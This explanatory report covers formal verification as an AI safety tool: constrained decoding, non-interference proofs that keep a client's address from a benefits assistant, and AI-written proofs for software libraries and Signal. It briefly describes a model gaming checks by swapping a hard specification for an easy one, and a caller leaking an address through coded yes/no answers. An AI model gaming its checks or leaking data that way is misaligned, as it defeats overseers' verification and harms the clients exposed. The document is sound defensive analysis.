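Existing uses of formal verification support the objection about the world model. Engineers used a formal tool to check software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The proof covered errors in the software's design, but not the atmosphere, the hardware or the landing itself.

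The dispute is sharpest over biology. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that DNA-making machines should require a proof that each design is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds says this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what all of human DNA does. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell.

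Proponents have a partial answer, because the proposal doesn't require perfect prediction. A world model can allow for unknowns, and the proof can give a cautious upper limit on the risk. A DNA machine could reject any design not shown to be safe, though it might then reject many useful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that testing is inadequate against attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. This is a good reason to want a proof, but the world model would still be just as hard to build.

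Developers might also avoid verifying the huge network by extracting part of what it has learned and rewriting that part as ordinary code that a program can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes this approach and compares it to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write one that recognises their mother's face the way they do. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doubts that such software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Someone could also turn a verified advice tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

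Progress on the full proposal has been slow. The 2025 consensus says that sound world models "remain challenging to construct", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists them as a research topic, along with extracting verified programs. For now, an office that wants a proof has to choose a smaller system or a simpler property, such as which callers the lookup program allows to open a client's file.

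## What can be proved about outputs and surrounding software

Nobody can yet prove much about a network as large as the benefits assistant's. But ordinary software controls which tokens the decoder may pick, which records reach the model and which programs the office installs. A proof about that software can hold regardless of what the network computes.

### Removing the tokens that break the format

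Constrained decoding forces a model's output to follow a grammar, which is a set of rules defining the valid texts. A very strict grammar for the assistant might allow only "payment date", "missing forms" and "transfer", and leave other software to turn each choice into a reply. The decoder then works like this:

1. The model computes a score for every token, as usual.
2. The software works out which tokens could come next and still lead to a valid output.
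3. It gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.
4. The decoder picks one of the remaining tokens, and the cycle repeats. The end marker is available only when the text is a complete valid output.

After every step, the text is the beginning of some valid output, and the model can stop only at a complete one, so every completed output is valid. The argument doesn't depend on the weights or the prompt, so it gives a deterministic guarantee for every input, including an attacker's, as long as the software applies the grammar correctly. None of the three valid outputs contains an address, so no completed output does.

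The guarantee doesn't cover outputs that reach the length limit before they are complete. A long form might stop halfway through a field, so the office's software has to detect unfinished outputs and discard them.

A valid output can also be false, and the grammar can make this more likely. Suppose the only valid answers are "Payment due Friday" and "Transfer to a caseworker", and the model is equally likely to start with "Payment" or "Transfer". Without the grammar, it would follow "Payment" with "details unavailable" 99% of the time and "due Friday" 1% of the time, and it would always follow "Transfer" with "to a caseworker". The grammar rules out "details", so every answer that starts with "Payment" has to end with "due Friday", and half of all callers are told that a payment is due on Friday. If the software instead let the model write without the grammar and discarded the invalid answers,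 only about 1% of the remaining answers would be "Payment due Friday".

An assistant can leak a client's address using only valid outputs. A caller could ask it to choose "transfer" if the client lives on Mill Lane and "missing forms" if not. If the assistant knows the address and complies, its choice reveals whether the client lives there without naming the street. Ten two-way choices are enough to identify one street among 1,024.

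Experiments have given conflicting results on whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that models generally reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format, though some did better at classification. One cause was the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't help. dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, repeated three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with prompts that matched the format better. Accuracy rose from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77% and from 41% to 44%. The company had an interest in the result and the models are old, but a format that leaves room for reasoning before the answer seems to do little harm to accuracy.

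### Keeping the address away from the assistant

An assistant can't copy an address from the records if the software never gives it one. When someone calls about a client, the lookup program could return the payment dates, deadlines and missing forms and leave out the address. If two versions of the database differ only in the client's address, the model then receives exactly the same context from both, and so

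$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, address } a) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, address } b).$$

Computer scientists call this property non-interference. It prevents coded answers like "transfer" for Mill Lane as well as open ones, because the answer can't depend on something the model never received. It holds for any model and any question. The proof covers a lookup program of perhaps a few dozen lines, not a network with billions of weights.

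Non-interference doesn't guarantee that a reply contains no client's home address, because the assistant may still guess an address or repeat one the caller gave. If a former partner asks, "Is she still at 14 Mill Lane?", the assistant might reply, "Yes, she's still at 14 Mill Lane." If that is her address, the script counts a failure. The assistant would have been just as likely to say yes if she had moved, so its answer is no evidence of where she lives, but the caller doesn't know that and may go to the house. The office would therefore still want its filter and an instruction never to confirm an address.

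The address must not reach the model by another route either. It might appear in a scanned letter or in a caseworker's note that the client has "moved in with her sister on Mill Lane". If the contractor trained the model on recordings of past calls, some addresses may be in its weights.

The software also has to use something more reliable than the conversation, such as a caseworker's login, to decide who may see an address. If it lets the assistant decide whether the caller is entitled to an address, the carer problem comes back. When a job needs the address, such as posting a form to a client, the assistant can call a separate program that prints the label and sends the form without passing the address to the model.

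### Programs that come with a proof

When the output is a program, a grammar can guarantee little about what that program does. If the office asks a model to write the new lookup program, it could also ask for a proof that the program never gives an address to anyone but a caseworker.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than finding two numbers whose product is 8,051. Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, programs that let people and models write proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules. The office would use one as follows:

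1. A person writes the specification, such as "for every request from someone who is not a caseworker, the result contains no address".
2. The model writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. The kernel checks the proof, and the office installs the program only if the kernel accepts it.

The office doesn't need to trust the model, because an incorrect proof fails the check whether the error is accidental or deliberate. *May June 2025 progress in guaranteed safe AI* describes a proposal to produce and check a proof whenever a model completes a piece of code. The company's large computers would find the proof, and the user's small computer would check it.

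*AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* calls a checker of this kind a "proof oracle". In its case studies of real bugs, a formal specification distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code, which the project's own tests couldn't do. The paper also describes problems for which the code passed its tests but no proof or disproof was found within the time limit, so a missing proof doesn't show that a program is faulty.

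The model must not be able to change the specification, or it could replace a hard statement with an easy one. Fixing the statement in advance also greatly reduces how much people have to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Someone must check that the final statement and the definitions it uses correctly express Fermat's Last Theorem, but they can do so without reading the whole proof.

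Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for this approach to be practical for most software. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that every transaction a blockchain accepts can pay its fees. Writing that proof by hand took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company would not be surprised if AI agents could now do over 95% of the work.

### From fuzz tests to proofs

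The largest trial so far started from existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-verification company.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software. A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. A second program, the fuzzer, generates many strings and watches for crashes. Even a long run without a crash shows only that the strings it tried did not cause one.

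The entry point already defines what counts as an input, and the fuzzer's alarm defines a failure, so together they contain most of a specification. The team turned them into a statement about inputs nobody had tried:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB, the program exits normally.}$$

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes, memory-safety errors (such as writing outside the space reserved for data) and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers build into the code. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

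A proof can cover them all because it reasons about the program's steps. Suppose the benefits office has a routine that copies text into a line with 100 places, numbered 0 to 99:

```
i = 0
while i < 100 and i < length(text):
    line[i] = text[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The value of `i` starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative. The loop runs only while `i` is below 100. Every letter therefore goes into a place between 0 and 99, however long the text is. If the programmer had written `i <= 100` by mistake, the proof would fail for `i = 100`, because the line has no place 100. The programmer could use that failure to find an input that triggers the bug, namely any text of more than 100 letters.

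Proofs about real programs are far longer. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, and the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions at about 600,000 lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same total, while Keles writes of "a billion lines". The lower figure fits better, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would make 143 million.

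OpenNET reports that, while working on the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of its reserved memory. In a separate experiment with seven planted bugs, random testing missed five. Because the sample is so small, the 95% interval for the share that random testing misses would run from 29% to 96%, even if the planted bugs were typical. But a bug that crashes the program on even one input under 64 MB makes the statement false, so the statement can have no valid proof.

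### What the no-crash proofs cover

The proofs apply to particular compiled programs running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. RISC-V is a fairly simple processor design, and Anthropic acknowledges that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", the usual designs for servers and phones. The proof doesn't cover the benefits office's server, which probably runs a differently compiled copy of the same library. That copy may well contain the bugs Claude found, so the fixes are useful to more people than the proofs are.

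A program can also meet the specification and still do the wrong thing. A lookup program that gave every caller the client's address and then exited normally would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for behaviour that breaks the unwritten rules of how a program should work, and points out that these bugs rarely trigger automated alarms.

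Part of the project addressed correctness. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows the published standard for its format. The proof was possible because the standard already defined what the code should do.

### Proofs about Signal's messages

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal proves properties much closer to the address rule, because they concern who can learn what. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent writes specifications with human guidance and a team of others writes the proofs. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel verifies it against the approved specification.

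They applied it to libsignal, the code that implements Signal's encryption. One of the properties they proved is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that messages become secret again some time after such a theft. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, resting on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. (The company's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives the less exact figure of "over three million".)

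According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program linked with libsignal that sets up two-person conversations and exchanges messages, but they don't cover key generation. Most of the results assume that the underlying encryption methods are secure and that the attacker has no quantum computer. A separate proof, using a more abstract model of encryption, covers the first key exchange against a future quantum attacker.

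The team also checked that its specification was strong enough to be useful. It put two old bugs back into test versions of the program and proved that each version broke one of the security theorems. Meta's ACH similarly plants faults to find out whether tests detect them. The team's check would have exposed a specification that allowed either bug, though two bugs are a small sample. The whole project took four weeks.

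### What people still have to trust

Nobody has to review an accepted proof, but Keles objects that the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof assistant are hard to review. Because a proof makes a claim about every input, a mistake in any of them can undermine the whole result. Keles accepts that working with compiled code removes some of the risk, since the proof no longer depends on the compiler or on a model of the programming language. But it still depends on models of the processor and of Linux, and Keles still considers the part that has to be trusted "huge".

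Mistakes in these parts do happen. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They found 11 bugs in its core and one in the model of the RISC-V processor that the proofs relied on. If that bug had gone unnoticed, Rocq's proof checker could have accepted a proof that held for the model but not for a real RISC-V processor.

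Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a fault in Lean. For a request to extract one byte of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but its faster compiled version gave the entire text. A user could combine these results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault was outside the kernel, so it didn't affect proofs that don't use the compiled version.

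Leip (2026) gives a good reply to part of Keles's objection in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, which argues that the checker and the machine model are one-time work because every later proof can reuse them. People can also check them in several ways. *Signal Shot pre launch* points out that Lean has several independent kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them. For the Signal work, the trusted lines are about 0.4% of the proof. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 130 hours, whereas reading the proof would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

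Testers can compare a formal model of a program with the program itself. For Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), AI agents translated functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean and ran each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. This is a sensible precaution, and the project produced 418 bug reports. But the evidence that the translations match the real program still comes from tests rather than proof.

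The specification is harder to reuse, because each program needs its own. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They say a model that does everything itself finds bugs very effectively but doesn't settle whether the code is correct. Checking a proof with several kernels doesn't reveal a wrong specification, because they would all accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

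Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list what they have proved and what they trust. For example, Leip's result covers every run of one small program on x86, but assumes a specific processor, an operating system that never refuses requests for memory, and no outside interference. The proved statement also holds if the program crashes while starting up.

The benefits office's list would include the operating system. Keeping the address out of the assistant's context doesn't protect it if the assistant can run commands on the same machine and read the address database directly. The xv6 proofs show that the system doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly, but not yet that one program can't obtain another's data.
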